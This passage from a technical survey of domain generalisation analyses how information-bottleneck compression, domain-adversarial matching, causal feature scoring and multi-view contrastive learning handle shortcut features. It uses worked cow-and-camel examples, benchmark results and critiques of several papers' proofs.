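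Deng and Jia argue that separation is easy to achieve in high dimensions, because a hyperplane can almost always split as many random points as there are dimensions, whatever their labels. They tested this with 100 to 10,000 dimensions, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in all 100 runs. If each environment contributes one shortcut value per class, a shortcut with 1,000 dimensions is likely to remain separable with fewer than 500 environments. Real backgrounds violate this assumption because they vary from picture to picture, so thousands of pictures from a few environments can make separation much harder.

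### Does a nonlinear encoder restore the tie?

Both problems rely on the encoder being linear. A linear encoder that uses u at all has to pass on every distinct value of u, but a nonlinear encoder can apply a threshold and output only the sign. In the first problem, the sign of u is constant within each training environment, so it has zero entropy there, like the shortcut. In the second, the sign of u has 1 bit of entropy, the same as the sign of the shortcut. The shortcut therefore loses its advantage in both problems, and the two features are tied again.

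The same is true whenever two features each determine the label. A representation that allows error-free predictions needs at least H(Y) bits, because H(Z) ≥ I(Z;Y) = H(Y). An encoder can reach this minimum by computing the label from either feature, however many values the feature has. With a nonlinear encoder, compression therefore no longer favours the shortcut, but it doesn't favour the invariant feature either. A representation that relies on the shortcut is now optimal even if the shortcut has higher entropy.

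Training still ends at one of the tied solutions, probably the one that uses the feature that is easier to threshold. In the first problem that feature is the shortcut, whose values are 2 away from zero, while u comes within 1 of zero. In the second it is u, which stays at least 2 away from zero, while the shortcut comes within 0.5. Deng and Jia note that gradient descent on separable data is known to favour features with wide margins, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns a model in which stochastic gradient descent favours the shortcut.

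### Asking someone to label an altered example

Since the training data can't break the tie, Deng and Jia get the missing information from outside. Their algorithm, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear encoder with IB-ERM.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the input into the directions that the encoder uses and those it ignores.
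3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. One has a large negative value in every direction the encoder uses, the other a large positive value, and neither changes anything else.
4. Ask a person for the labels of both copies. If the labels differ, the encoder has found the invariant features and the algorithm stops. If they are the same, the encoder has found a shortcut, so remove those directions from the input and start again.

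In the cow pictures, this means changing the background drastically and asking whether the animal is still a cow. One pair of answers per round is enough in theory, and the method needs only a single training environment. But someone must be able to label the altered inputs, and pushing some combination of pixels in a real photograph to an extreme value may produce an image that nobody can interpret.

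Deng and Jia prove that CSIB succeeds even if the invariant features take new values. To avoid the impossibility result for such cases, they use a different restriction, which is that every linear classifier with the lowest possible error on the invariant features in training must also have the lowest possible error on them in the new environment. For example, an animal may have a new shape, but only if the classifiers that were best in training agree on how to label it.

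The proof also requires that the encoder in step 1 uses either invariant features or shortcuts, never a mixture. This holds when entropy is minimised, but Deng and Jia minimise variance in practice, and then it can fail. In their second problem, if every training score must be on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it, the lowest variance is 2.42 using u alone and 2.50 using the shortcut alone. A mixture with weights of 0.3 on u and 0.8 on v reaches 2.35, but it misclassifies the third of test examples where u is 2 or −2. Using variance therefore makes this counterexample less severe, but it also removes a step that CSIB depends on. Deng and Jia attribute the uneven results of some of their runs to using variance instead of entropy.

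Their synthetic tests had five invariant and five spurious dimensions. With three training environments and ten settings tried for each method, the average test errors were:

| Shortcut compared with the invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher entropy, much wider margin | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| lower entropy, similar margin | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
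| lower entropy, much narrower margin | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Adding the bottleneck to ERM halved the error when the shortcut had higher entropy and raised it to chance level when the shortcut had lower entropy. In the last row, ERM did fairly well before compression pushed it towards the shortcut. IRM did about as well as CSIB in the last two rows, although Theorem 2 gives it no guarantee there. With only three settings tried, IRM's errors were 0.50 and 0.21. Deng and Jia chose the settings using 20 test samples, which may have helped IRM find the good solutions.

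The first row is a version of the cow and camel problem in which the background always matches the animal. When Deng and Jia put back the original problem's few mismatched backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the animal perfectly, the error of all five methods fell to 0.00. ERM and IRM reached this only with an extra linear layer before the classifier. Without it, their error stayed at 0.45, even though the layer doesn't change which functions the model can represent. Deng and Jia don't explain this difference.

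They also tried the coloured digits with noisy binary labels. ERM and IB-ERM both reached 9.9% accuracy, which is what a classifier that relies only on colour would get. IRM reached 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%. Random label errors limit a classifier that uses only the digit's shape to about 75%, so CSIB was a good way short of the best possible result, but it was the only method that beat guessing. (IB-IRM did far better in Ahuja and colleagues' version of this test, so the set-ups or the tuning must have differed.)

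### What a representation can't afford to lose

Vuong and colleagues put the problem in more general terms. They assume that causal factors determine the label and that other factors of the environment are merely correlated with it. An invariant representation C is a function of the input that depends only on the causal factors and gives the right label probabilities. They call Z invariance-preserving if it keeps everything the input reveals about C:

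I(Z;C) = I(X;C)

Z may also contain other information. They prove in Theorem 3.4 that some classifier on top of Z is optimal in every domain if and only if Z is invariance-preserving.

If Z preserves C, a classifier can compute C from Z and then predict the label from C. Conversely, if Z has lost part of C, it merges some inputs that need different predictions, and any classifier that uses Z must get some of them wrong. A new domain can consist almost entirely of those inputs. This happened with the foggy photographs, where the encoder had merged a cow on sand with a camel on grass.

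The theorem requires C to be as coarse as possible. In Deng and Jia's second problem, u itself, which carries 2.585 bits, satisfies Vuong and colleagues' definition of an invariant representation. The sign of u carries only 1 bit, so it doesn't preserve u, but it still allows optimal predictions in every domain. The theorem is correct if C merges all causal factors with the same label probabilities.

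Vuong and colleagues regard many methods for domain generalisation as ways of narrowing down the set of predictors that are optimal in the training domains. This improves the odds of picking a good one, provided that the good ones remain in the set. If the representation loses invariant information, none remain. They argue that compression carries this risk because the smallest representation tends to favour simple features, such as textures and backgrounds, over shapes. (They also report that stronger compression lowered accuracy on a benchmark, and they recommend ensembles as a way to retain more features.)

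Their formal argument is Corollary 4.2. Let Z_min be a representation with the lowest I(X;Z) among those that allow an optimal classifier for all training domains. The main text has

I(Z_min;C) < I(X;C),

and then states when equality holds, which a strict inequality would rule out. The appendix prints "≤", which is clearly what they meant. With "≤", the inequality follows from data processing and is true of any representation. The substance is in the condition for equality: it holds if and only if at least one of Vuong and colleagues' sufficient conditions for generalisation does. There are three:

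- The encoder is invariant.
- The training domains contain every combination of causal and environmental factors.
- The predictor is also optimal on every altered version of the data that leaves the causal factors intact.

The tie between outline and background gives a counterexample to the corollary. Let C be the outline and Z_min the background, which is one of the minimal choices. None of the three conditions holds, so the corollary rules out equality between I(Z_min;C) and I(X;C). But the background completely determines the outline on the training distribution, so both are 1 bit.

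Vuong and colleagues don't specify the distribution on which to measure the information. If outline and background are independent in that distribution, a representation that keeps only the background has I(Z_min;C) = 0, and the inequality is strict, as they intended. But a representation that keeps only the outline is equally small and preserves all the invariant information. The corollary then shows only that a minimal representation preserves the invariant information if it happens to be the invariant representation.

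The proof in the appendix has corresponding gaps. One step is the claim that, under any of the three conditions, every encoder that allows an optimal classifier in training is invariant. An encoder that copies its input is a counterexample if the training domains cover all combinations. Theorem 3.4 can replace this step if C is as coarse as possible. The converse shows only that Z_min and C are relabellings of each other on the distribution used to measure them, and in the tie the background is also a relabelling of the outline on the training distribution.

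Compression can violate the necessary condition, as the tie proves, but whether it does depends on which of several equally small representations training produces. Vuong and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck violates the condition is therefore too strong.

### Scoring features as causes

Yang and colleagues, who distinguished sufficient from necessary causes with the example of cat feet, propose to select features by the probability that they are both. For a feature value c, an alternative value c̄ and a label y, this probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the sum of two parts:

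- the share of cases with c̄ and without the label y in which changing the feature to c would bring about y
- the share of cases with c and y in which changing the feature to c̄ would remove y

Both are counterfactual, so nobody can observe them directly. Yang and colleagues rely on a result of Judea Pearl's that makes PNS computable under two assumptions. Exogeneity requires that setting the feature to a value has the same effect on the label probabilities as observing that value. Monotonicity requires that a change in the feature never pushes the label one way in some cases and the opposite way in others. Then

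PNS = P(Y = y | C = c) − P(Y = y | C = c̄).

For the tied cow pictures, this formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 for both the outline and the background, so the tie remains. The true PNS of the background is zero, because putting sand behind a cow doesn't turn it into a camel. The formula is wrong for the background because exogeneity fails: sand in a training picture implies a camel, so the label probabilities observed in training differ from those that would result from changing the background.

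Checking exogeneity is therefore essential. Yang and colleagues give a condition for each of three possible causal structures: the label is independent of the input given the feature, the feature is independent of the domain, or the label is independent of the domain given the feature. If both animals are equally common in every training domain, the background in the tie satisfies all three conditions.

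The CaSN method trains an encoder and a classifier against another network, which generates alternative representations at least a distance δ from the original. The method penalises the classifier when its prediction stays the same for these alternatives. CaSN also includes a KL penalty like the one in the variational information bottleneck. It assumes that the representations of different classes are more than δ apart.

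Yang and colleagues also bound the error in a new domain, using the training error and an additional term for inputs that couldn't occur in training. In a country where background and animal are independent, half the pictures show a combination that never occurred in training. The additional term must allow for the worst possible result on all of these pictures, which are exactly the ones where the outline and the background disagree.

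In a synthetic test with a single domain, CaSN's representation still captured the true cause when the shortcut was strong, but it also picked up more of the shortcut. Its distance correlation (a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relations) with the cause was 0.90 when the shortcut was weak and 0.91 when it was strong. Its correlation with the shortcut rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, CaSN averaged 86.0% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for ERM. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, CaSN averaged 77.2% and ERM 77.5%. On the hardest domain, CaSN scored 80.2% to ERM's 79.3% on PACS, and 64.8% to 64.3% on VLCS. These differences are about the size of the standard errors or smaller, so they are little evidence that either method is better.

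Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, also point out that a causal score for "the first coordinate" has no fixed meaning unless each part of the representation stands for the same thing in every domain. Suppose one encoder outputs the outline and the background as separate numbers, and another outputs their sum and difference. With suitable classifiers, the two models make identical predictions. But changing the first number affects only the outline in the first model, and both features in the second.

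Cheng and Li divide the representation into segments that are meant to have such a fixed meaning. To test whether a segment is necessary, they replace it with one from another training picture and measure how often the classifier is still right. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep it, replace everything else, and measure how often the classifier is wrong. Lower rates are better on both tests. They report consistent improvements on benchmarks with several domains.

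In the tie, these scores show which feature the classifier uses, which isn't necessarily the feature that causes the label. If a classifier relies on the background, swapping only the outline changes none of its predictions, so the background gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Swapping the background makes half the predictions wrong, so the background also looks necessary, with a score of 0.5 against 1 for the outline (lower means more necessary). The scores favour the shortcut because Cheng and Li compare each new prediction with the original picture's label. In CSIB, a person labels the altered example afresh, which adds information that the training data don't contain.

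## Removing domain information directly

Compression removes domain information only as part of removing everything else, and partial compression can leave all the domain information in place. If the training pictures have domain labels, a method can penalise domain information directly.

### Adversaries and matched distributions

The best-known way to remove domain information from Z is to train an adversary, a second classifier, to predict the domain from Z while training the encoder to make it fail. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) places a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, the same sign reversal that Dubois and colleagues use in the decodable bottleneck. The layer has no weights, and ordinary gradient descent trains the whole network.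 *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) develops the same method, usually known as DANN.

Both papers are about domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled data from the target domain. In domain generalisation there is no target data, so the adversary can only compare the training domains with one another. Even if the adversary does no better than guessing, the representation may still contain domain information, as with any failed probe.

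Other methods do without an adversary and minimise a distance between the feature distributions of different domains. Wang and colleagues sort the methods by what they try to make equal:

- Overall matching requires P(Z|D) = P(Z), which means I(Z;D) = 0.
- Class-conditional matching requires P(Z|Y,D) = P(Z|Y), which means I(Z;D|Y) = 0.

Overall matching can fail badly even when the classifier makes no errors in the source domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with one-dimensional inputs. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, makes no errors in either domain.

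If the encoder adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, the features of both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no adversary can tell them apart. But every point in that interval has label 1 in one domain and label 0 in the other, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to exactly 1.

### The cost when class frequencies differ

In that example both labels are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues also prove that overall matching forces errors whenever the label frequencies differ. For two classes the proof goes as follows, with d as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

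1. The same classifier turns Z into predictions in both domains. By the data processing inequality, the distributions of predictions are no further apart than those of Z.
2. Since d obeys the triangle inequality, the distance between the true label distributions is at most the distance between the predictions plus, for each domain, the distance from predictions to true labels.
3. In each domain, the distance from predictions to true labels is at most the square root of the error rate.
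4. Together, d(labels) ≤ d(features) + √ε₁ + √ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates. If the labels are at least as far apart as the features, it follows that ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½(d(labels) − d(features))².

For the two countries where 90% and 10% of the pictures show cows, d(labels)² is 0.531, which equals I(Y;D). Perfect matching therefore forces the error rates to add up to at least 0.27.

The actual error is much higher. If Z has the same distribution in both countries, the classifier must answer "cow" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first country answers "cow" 90% of the time, so in the second, where 10% of the animals are cows, it is wrong on at least 80% of the pictures. For any other classifier that uses Z, the error rates in the two countries also add up to at least 0.8. The same figure comes from a version of the theorem that Vuong and colleagues quote, which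 adds the losses themselves instead of their square roots, when the distance is total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event).

The error rates can add up to as little as 0.8 only if the encoder can detect which country a picture comes from, for instance from a mark in the corner. It could then represent four ninths of the cows in the first country as camels, and four ninths of the camels in the second as cows. An encoder that receives only the animal's appearance can match the two distributions only by discarding all information about the animal, and the error rates then add up to 1.

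*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms that combine invariant features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect by training DANN on three digit datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) whose label frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. They saw similar curves on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. The decline fits the theorem, but the difference in label frequencies may not be the only cause. The encoder may also have aligned the wrong classes, as in the one-dimensional example.

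### Matching within each class

Class-conditional matching removes the conflict, because a representation that keeps only the animal has I(Z;D|Y) = 0 whatever the class frequencies.

Matching within each class doesn't make one classifier right everywhere, though. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is left over:

P(Y|Z,D) = P(Z|Y,D) P(Y|D) / P(Z|D)

Suppose Z is a foggy outline that matches the animal 90% of the time in both countries. A camel outline then means a cow with probability 0.5 in the first country and 0.01 in the second, because cows are much more common in the first. The classifier needs the new domain's class frequencies to correct for this. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) notes that estimating these frequencies is inherently difficult without target labels. It also describes the assumption behind this approach, generalised label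 shift, under which the class frequencies and the raw inputs of each class may both change, as long as some feature map has the same distribution within each class in every domain.

*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) studies counting objects in images. It derives the difference in features that remains after ideal conditional matching, but states that this result alone doesn't guarantee lower error on the target domain.

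There are practical obstacles too. When the label is a continuous quantity, such as the direction of someone's gaze, there are infinitely many "classes" to match. *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) therefore compares the whole family of conditional distributions at once, using kernels. In the target domain it has to rely on labels that the model itself predicts. These are poor early in training if the domains differ a lot, so it adds some overall matching to make them more reliable. (Domain generalisation avoids this particular problem, since all its training domains have labels.)

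RC-ALIGN addresses shifts in class frequencies and in features together. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the error in terms of both shifts, and the method trains with a loss that pulls each example's features towards the average features of the same class in other domains. Good accuracy within every class limits the damage from new class frequencies. For example, a classifier that is equally accurate on cows and camels has the same overall accuracy whatever the proportion of each.

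Vuong and colleagues divide the data more finely, matching domains only among inputs that receive the same predicted label probabilities. If the predictor is optimal in every training domain, each such group has the same label frequencies in every domain, and the trade-off disappears. The posterior, and so the minimal sufficient representation, groups inputs in the same way. In practice the predictor is the model still being trained, so early groups may be wrong. The method averaged 64.6% on five benchmarks, against 62.6% for DANN. Their table shows it 2.2 points behind DANN on one dataset, although Vuong and colleagues write that it beat every baseline on every dataset.

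Wang and colleagues relax the requirement differently, requiring only that the most likely label for each value of Z be the same in every domain. Their loss compares the predicted probabilities of examples from the same class but does not constrain the positions of their features. If domains have a natural order, such as digits rotated by 15, 30 and 45 degrees, the features can keep that order, whereas matching the features across domains would erase it.

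### Equal support instead of equal distributions

In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) determine how much matching is necessary for an idealised learner who knows the source distribution exactly. The learner may pick any classifier on Z that is optimal in the source domain. An encoder's score is the target error of the worst such classifier, averaged over pairs of source and target domains.

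They make two main assumptions. The first, their form of covariate shift, is that the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain where that input occurs. The second is that the set of best predictions is the same in every domain. For plain classification, this means that each class is the best prediction for at least one input in every domain. The foggy photographs violate the first assumption under log loss, because their label probabilities change in the new country.

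Under these assumptions, an encoder is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some classifier on Z predicts the label as well, across all domains, as the best classifier on the input X.
- Z has the same support in every domain, meaning that each value of Z that occurs in one domain also occurs in all the others.

If both hold, every value of Z in the target also occurs in the source and has the same right answer there, so a classifier that is optimal in the source is also optimal in the target. If the supports differ, some value of Z in the target never occurs in the source. The source data don't constrain the answer for that value, so at least one of the classifiers that are optimal in the source gets it wrong. An example is the very green background that led a classifier to label a camel as a cow.

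Support ignores how often a value occurs, which makes it a far weaker demand than equal distributions. The two countries with 90% and 10% cows show the difference. Let the tint match the country 90% of the time, independently of the animal, and let each picture also carry a mark unique to its country:

| What Z keeps | Same distribution | Same within each class | Same support | Lowest sum of the two error rates |
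|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| label | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| label and tint | no | no | yes | 0 |
| label and mark | no | no | no | 0 |

The second and third rows are both optimal. The third keeps domain-specific information that a class-conditional adversary would try to remove, but the training data from either country includes both animals in both tints, so the tint does no harm. The last row also allows perfect predictions, but only if the classifier is trained on both countries. A classifier trained on one country may predict anything from the other country's mark.

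This depends on the learner knowing the source distribution exactly. A value that occurs once in a million source pictures is in the support, but a classifier would learn little about it from any real training set.

The best prediction satisfies both of the theorem's conditions when used as Z, so a maximally compressed representation can be optimal. But it has to be the best prediction on all domains, including unsampled ones. In the tie between outline and background, an encoder that keeps only the background does not meet this requirement when a cow appears on sand.

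### No guarantee without target information

Source data alone can't close that gap. Ruan and colleagues compare any representation chosen on the source domain with a constant one, which gives the classifier no information about the input. Under minor assumptions, for every target domain outside the source's support where the chosen representation does better than the constant, there are many where it does strictly worse. Roughly, this is because the encoder has to group unseen inputs with seen ones, and the source data don't determine which groupings are right.

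This count includes conceivable domains regardless of how likely they are. It rules out a guarantee, but a method could still work well on most of the domains people encounter.

Their experiment on PACS measured the effect in the worst case. They trained an encoder either on all four domains or on all but the target, then looked for a classifier that fits the source and does as badly as possible on the target. This classifier's average log-likelihood was −0.8 when the encoder had seen the target domain and −4.2 when it hadn't.

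The missing information can come from target labels or from a suitable augmentation, a random variable A generated from each input. Inputs with the same distribution of augmentations must have the same best prediction, so that A preserves the label, and every domain must produce the same set of augmentation distributions. If both conditions hold, an encoder that maximises I(A;Z) while keeping the support of Z the same across domains is optimal, and no labels are needed to train it.

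Rotating a picture or changing its colours meets the first requirement but not the second, because a rotated sketch is still recognisably a sketch. Captions come close to meeting both. People describe a photograph of a dog and a drawing of a dog in much the same words, though they occasionally add "sketch of" for the drawing. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their texts, performs so well on new domains.

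For the support condition they offer two penalties. The first replaces the trained adversary with a comparison inside each batch. It measures how similar an image's representation is to all the others, and penalises the encoder if most of the similarity falls on images from the same domain. A trained adversary's loss is only an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty about the domain, so an encoder can raise that bound without removing any domain information. The second penalty is the entropy of the representation Z, which for a deterministic encoder equals I(X;Z). Because I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;D), this penalty can limit domain information without domain labels. It is stricter than removing domain information alone, since compression also merges inputs within a domain.

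In these results, most of the improvement came from pre-training. On PACS, ordinary training reached 86.7% and a small CLIP model with a linear classifier reached 90.3%. Fine-tuning CLIP without a penalty gave 91.2%, and adding the domain penalty gave 92.0%. Across five benchmarks, the penalty added about 1 point. On wildlife-camera pictures, which CLIP's training data probably didn't cover, the same model with the penalty reached only 36.2%, against 53.0% for ordinary training. DINO, a model pre-trained with standard augmentations, reached 76.1% on PACS even with the penalty. That fits the argument about captions, though DINO and CLIP also differ in their training images. Ruan and colleagues used target data to choose the settings, which their theory permits but a real user couldn't do.

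The entropy penalty was tested separately on a larger CLIP model, which was fine-tuned on 400 million image–text pairs with and without the penalty. A classifier was then trained on ImageNet and evaluated on seven shifted versions of it. Average accuracy was 51.3% with the penalty and 50.0% without, and the penalty improved accuracy on all seven. The original CLIP, with no fine-tuning, averaged 52.6%, higher than both.

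### Breaking a known nuisance's link with the label

Sometimes people can name the nuisance in advance. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, assume that domains differ only in how a nuisance N relates to the label, so the label frequencies p(y) and the way label and nuisance produce a picture, p(x|y,n), stay the same. Unlike Achille and Soatto's nuisances, N may be strongly correlated with the label in training. Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), needs only one training domain and requires N only during training.

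The first step builds a distribution in which N and Y are independent. One way is to give each training example the weight p(y)/p(y|n). Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs show the animal on its usual background and 100 don't, with both animals equally common. The usual ones get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the others 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each group counts as 500 photographs and the background no longer predicts the animal. However, 100 photographs then carry half the total weight. If every photograph shows the animal on its usual background, reweighting can't make the outline more predictive than the background. The other way is to train a generative model of p(x|y,n) and use it to produce pictures with randomly paired animals and backgrounds.

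Reweighting alone isn't enough if some features mix the label with the nuisance. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, x₁ is the label minus the nuisance plus noise, and x₂ is the label plus the nuisance plus less noise. The best predictor on the randomised data relies more on x₂ because it is less noisy, so some of the nuisance remains in the output. The quality of the prediction then changes when the relation between the nuisance and the label changes. The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this problem because the nuisance cancels out.

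The second step therefore restricts the choice to representations for which N provides no further information about the label once Z is known, or I(Y;N|Z) = 0 on the randomised data. Among these it picks the one with the highest I(Z;Y). Puli and colleagues prove two things about this set:

- Predictions from any representation in it are at least as good, in every domain of the family, as guessing from the label frequencies.
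- If the set contains a representation that makes all the others redundant, one with the highest I(Z;Y) is as good as or better than every other member in every domain at once.

Removing domain information directly does not require the representation to be minimal. If the task is to tell cows from penguins, an image of the whole animal without its background is optimal, and so is the number of legs, which contains much less information.

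The condition also allows a representation to keep some information about the nuisance, which can be useful. Suppose the outline is always right in bright pictures and right 80% of the time in dark ones, and half the pictures are dark. Brightness alone gives no information about the animal, but outline and brightness together carry 0.64 bits about it, against 0.53 for the outline alone, because brightness indicates how reliable the outline is. If cameras differ in how many dark pictures they take, class-conditional matching rules out a representation that keeps the brightness, even though the relation between outline, brightness and animal is the same for every camera.

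Puli and colleagues' practical algorithm gives up this advantage. With the conditional penalty alone, training can get stuck on representations that contain only the nuisance, such as whether there is snow, because these satisfy the condition without predicting anything. The algorithm therefore requires the pair (Z, Y) to be independent of N. A critic network enforces this by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and nuisance from those in which the nuisance has been shuffled.

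They tested NuRD on data where the link between nuisance and label is reversed, or nearly so, after training:

| Test | Ordinary training | NuRD, reweighted | NuRD, generated | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic Gaussian data | 39% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| water and land birds | 66% | 83% | not reported | 90% |
| pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 41% | none |

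The reference is the best accuracy possible without the shortcut or, for the birds, the accuracy of a model trained on data without the link. N was the border of the picture for the birds and the border outside the lungs for the X-rays, so nobody had to cut out backgrounds by hand. Puli and colleagues chose their models using reweighted training data and no target labels. IB-IRM needed target labels on its version of the coloured digits, but it was not given the nuisance.

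Ignoring the shortcut lowers accuracy where the shortcut still works. On X-rays like those in training, accuracy fell from 89% to 75%. The bird and X-ray test sets had only 400 pictures each, and Puli and colleagues say the X-ray accuracy is too low for clinical use. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), which builds on NuRD, warns that statistical constraints of this kind may still not produce models that perform well out of distribution, because of difficulties in optimisation and generalisation.

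### Domain-specific features worth keeping

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, object to removing domain information. For example, photographs of fish often show the ocean, but sketches of fish don't. An encoder whose output must look the same for photographs and sketches has to discard the ocean, even though the ocean would help it recognise fish in a new collection of photographs.

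A representation is called domain-invariant if its overall distribution is the same in all training domains, and domain-specific if it differs between every two of them. If class frequencies differ between every two domains, a representation that contains only the label is therefore domain-specific, even though its I(Z;D|Y) is zero.

According to their theorem, if inputs X₁ and X₂ from two domains are paired by a common label Y, the best invariant representation of X₁ carries exactly I(X₁;Y|X₂) less information about Y than X₁ does. This is not true in general. Let X₁ and X₂ each consist of a domain tag and a foggy outline that matches the animal 90% of the time, with independent errors. Then I(X₁;Y|X₂) is 0.21 bits, but the loss is zero, because the outline has the same distribution in both domains and keeps all 0.53 bits that X₁ has about the animal. The proof fails because it sets to zero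 a quantity that the invariant representation only minimises.

The weaker claim, that invariance *can* discard label information, is right. In the foggy photographs, dropping the background loses 0.21 of the 0.74 bits of label information. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that whether those bits help depends on the new domain.

The mDSDI method trains two encoders. An adversary removes domain information from the first, while the second learns to make the domain easy to predict. A penalty pushes the covariance between their outputs towards zero, though the outputs may still depend on each other nonlinearly. A classifier uses both outputs. To favour domain-specific features that transfer, the method holds out each training domain in turn, updates the second encoder and the classifier on the others, and adjusts them so that this update also lowers the loss on the held-out domain.

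mDSDI averaged 67.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 66.1% for DANN. But CORAL reached 67.5%, and it is the kind of method that Bui and colleagues criticise, since it matches the means and covariances of features across domains. A lead of 0.4 points is weak evidence that mDSDI's domain-specific features caused the improvement.

A purpose-built test gave a much larger effect. Bui and colleagues coloured the background of handwritten digits by class, using different colours in each of three training domains. In the test domain, each class had a background similar to the one it had in some training domain. Accuracy was 65.7% with invariant features alone, 70.7% with domain-specific features alone, and 89.7% with the full method. The backgrounds were bound to help because the test was designed so that they would carry over. When the 1s in the test had the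 background that the 2s had in training, accuracy on the 1s fell by 40%.

Bui and colleagues reply that such reversals are rare, since camels are more common in deserts than in fields. That is a reasonable argument if the aim is good average accuracy over the domains where a model will probably be used. It doesn't address worst-case error, which Arjovsky and colleagues set out to minimise.

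## Learning minimal representations without labels

The methods so far use labels to determine which information is superfluous. Most pictures have no label, but a second view of the same input can take its place. The two views may be photographs of one cow from different angles, or two copies of one photograph, randomly cropped and recoloured. This approach assumes, as *MVEB* (2024) states, that either view is roughly enough for the later task and that both contain the same information about it. Anything that only one view contains must then be irrelevant to the task.

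Federici and colleagues make this precise. Let Z₁ be a representation of the view V₁. It is sufficient for the other view, V₂, if it keeps everything the two views share, so that I(Z₁;V₂) = I(V₁;V₂). The rest of its content is superfluous, by the same chain rule that applies to labels:

I(V₁;Z₁) = I(V₂;Z₁) + I(V₁;Z₁|V₂)

Removing the last term is safe if the views are mutually redundant, meaning that neither adds anything about the label Y once the other is known. This follows from a bound on the label information that Z₁ loses:

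I(V₁;Y|Z₁) ≤ I(V₁;V₂|Z₁) + I(V₁;Y|V₂)

If Z₁ is sufficient for V₂, then I(V₁;V₂|Z₁) is zero. If the views are mutually redundant, I(V₁;Y|V₂) is zero too, and Z₁ loses nothing.

The cow photographs show how much depends on the choice of views. Suppose again that the outline settles the label and the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures:

| The two views | Shared information | What a minimal Z₁ keeps |
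|---|---|---|
| two crops of one photograph, both showing animal and background | 1.47 bits | outline and background |
| a photograph and a copy with a random new background | 1 bit | outline |
| two separate photographs of the same kind of animal | 1 bit | outline |

With plain crops, a perfectly minimal representation keeps the shortcut, because both views contain it. Swapping the background removes the shortcut without labels, but someone has to know beforehand that the background should not matter. Pairing photographs by animal also removes it, but requires labels. This fails if every cow stands on grass, because the background then identifies the animal as well as the label does. The choice of views also determines how much domain information the representation keeps. In the four-bit example, random recolouring removes the camera's tint, and with it all 0.531 bits of domain-specific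 information, while cropping removes none.

Federici and colleagues describe two extremes. If the views share only the label information, their method is equivalent to the supervised information bottleneck. If the views are identical, no information is superfluous, so the method can't discard any.

### The multi-view bottleneck

Their training loss is

−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the encoder's output distributions for the two views, taken in both directions. The term −I(Z₁;Z₂) rewards shared information. D bounds the superfluous part from above in the same way as Fischer's penalty, with the encoder's output for the other view in place of a learned reference for each class. If the outputs are Gaussian with the same variance, D is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the penalty simply pulls the two codes together.

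On handwritten digits with small distortions, the compressed representation kept almost nothing except label information, and accuracy hardly fell when the classifier had only one labelled example per digit. On MIR-Flickr, a collection of images with user tags, stronger compression greatly raised accuracy when labels were scarce and slightly lowered it when all labels were available. Federici and colleagues attribute the drop to images and tags not being fully redundant. Both results concern how many labels a classifier needs on familiar data.

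Their test on sketches comes closer to a change of domain. The task is to find photographs of the object shown in a sketch, and their method reached a mean average precision of 0.856, against 0.810 for the best earlier method in their comparison. But they paired photographs and sketches by class, so training used labels, and it included both styles.

### Picking out the partner

The shared information I(Z₁;Z₂) is hard to calculate, so most methods use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It replaces the calculation with a multiple-choice test, as *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020) explains:

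1. Take one view of a photograph and N candidates, of which one is the photograph's other view and the rest come from other photographs.
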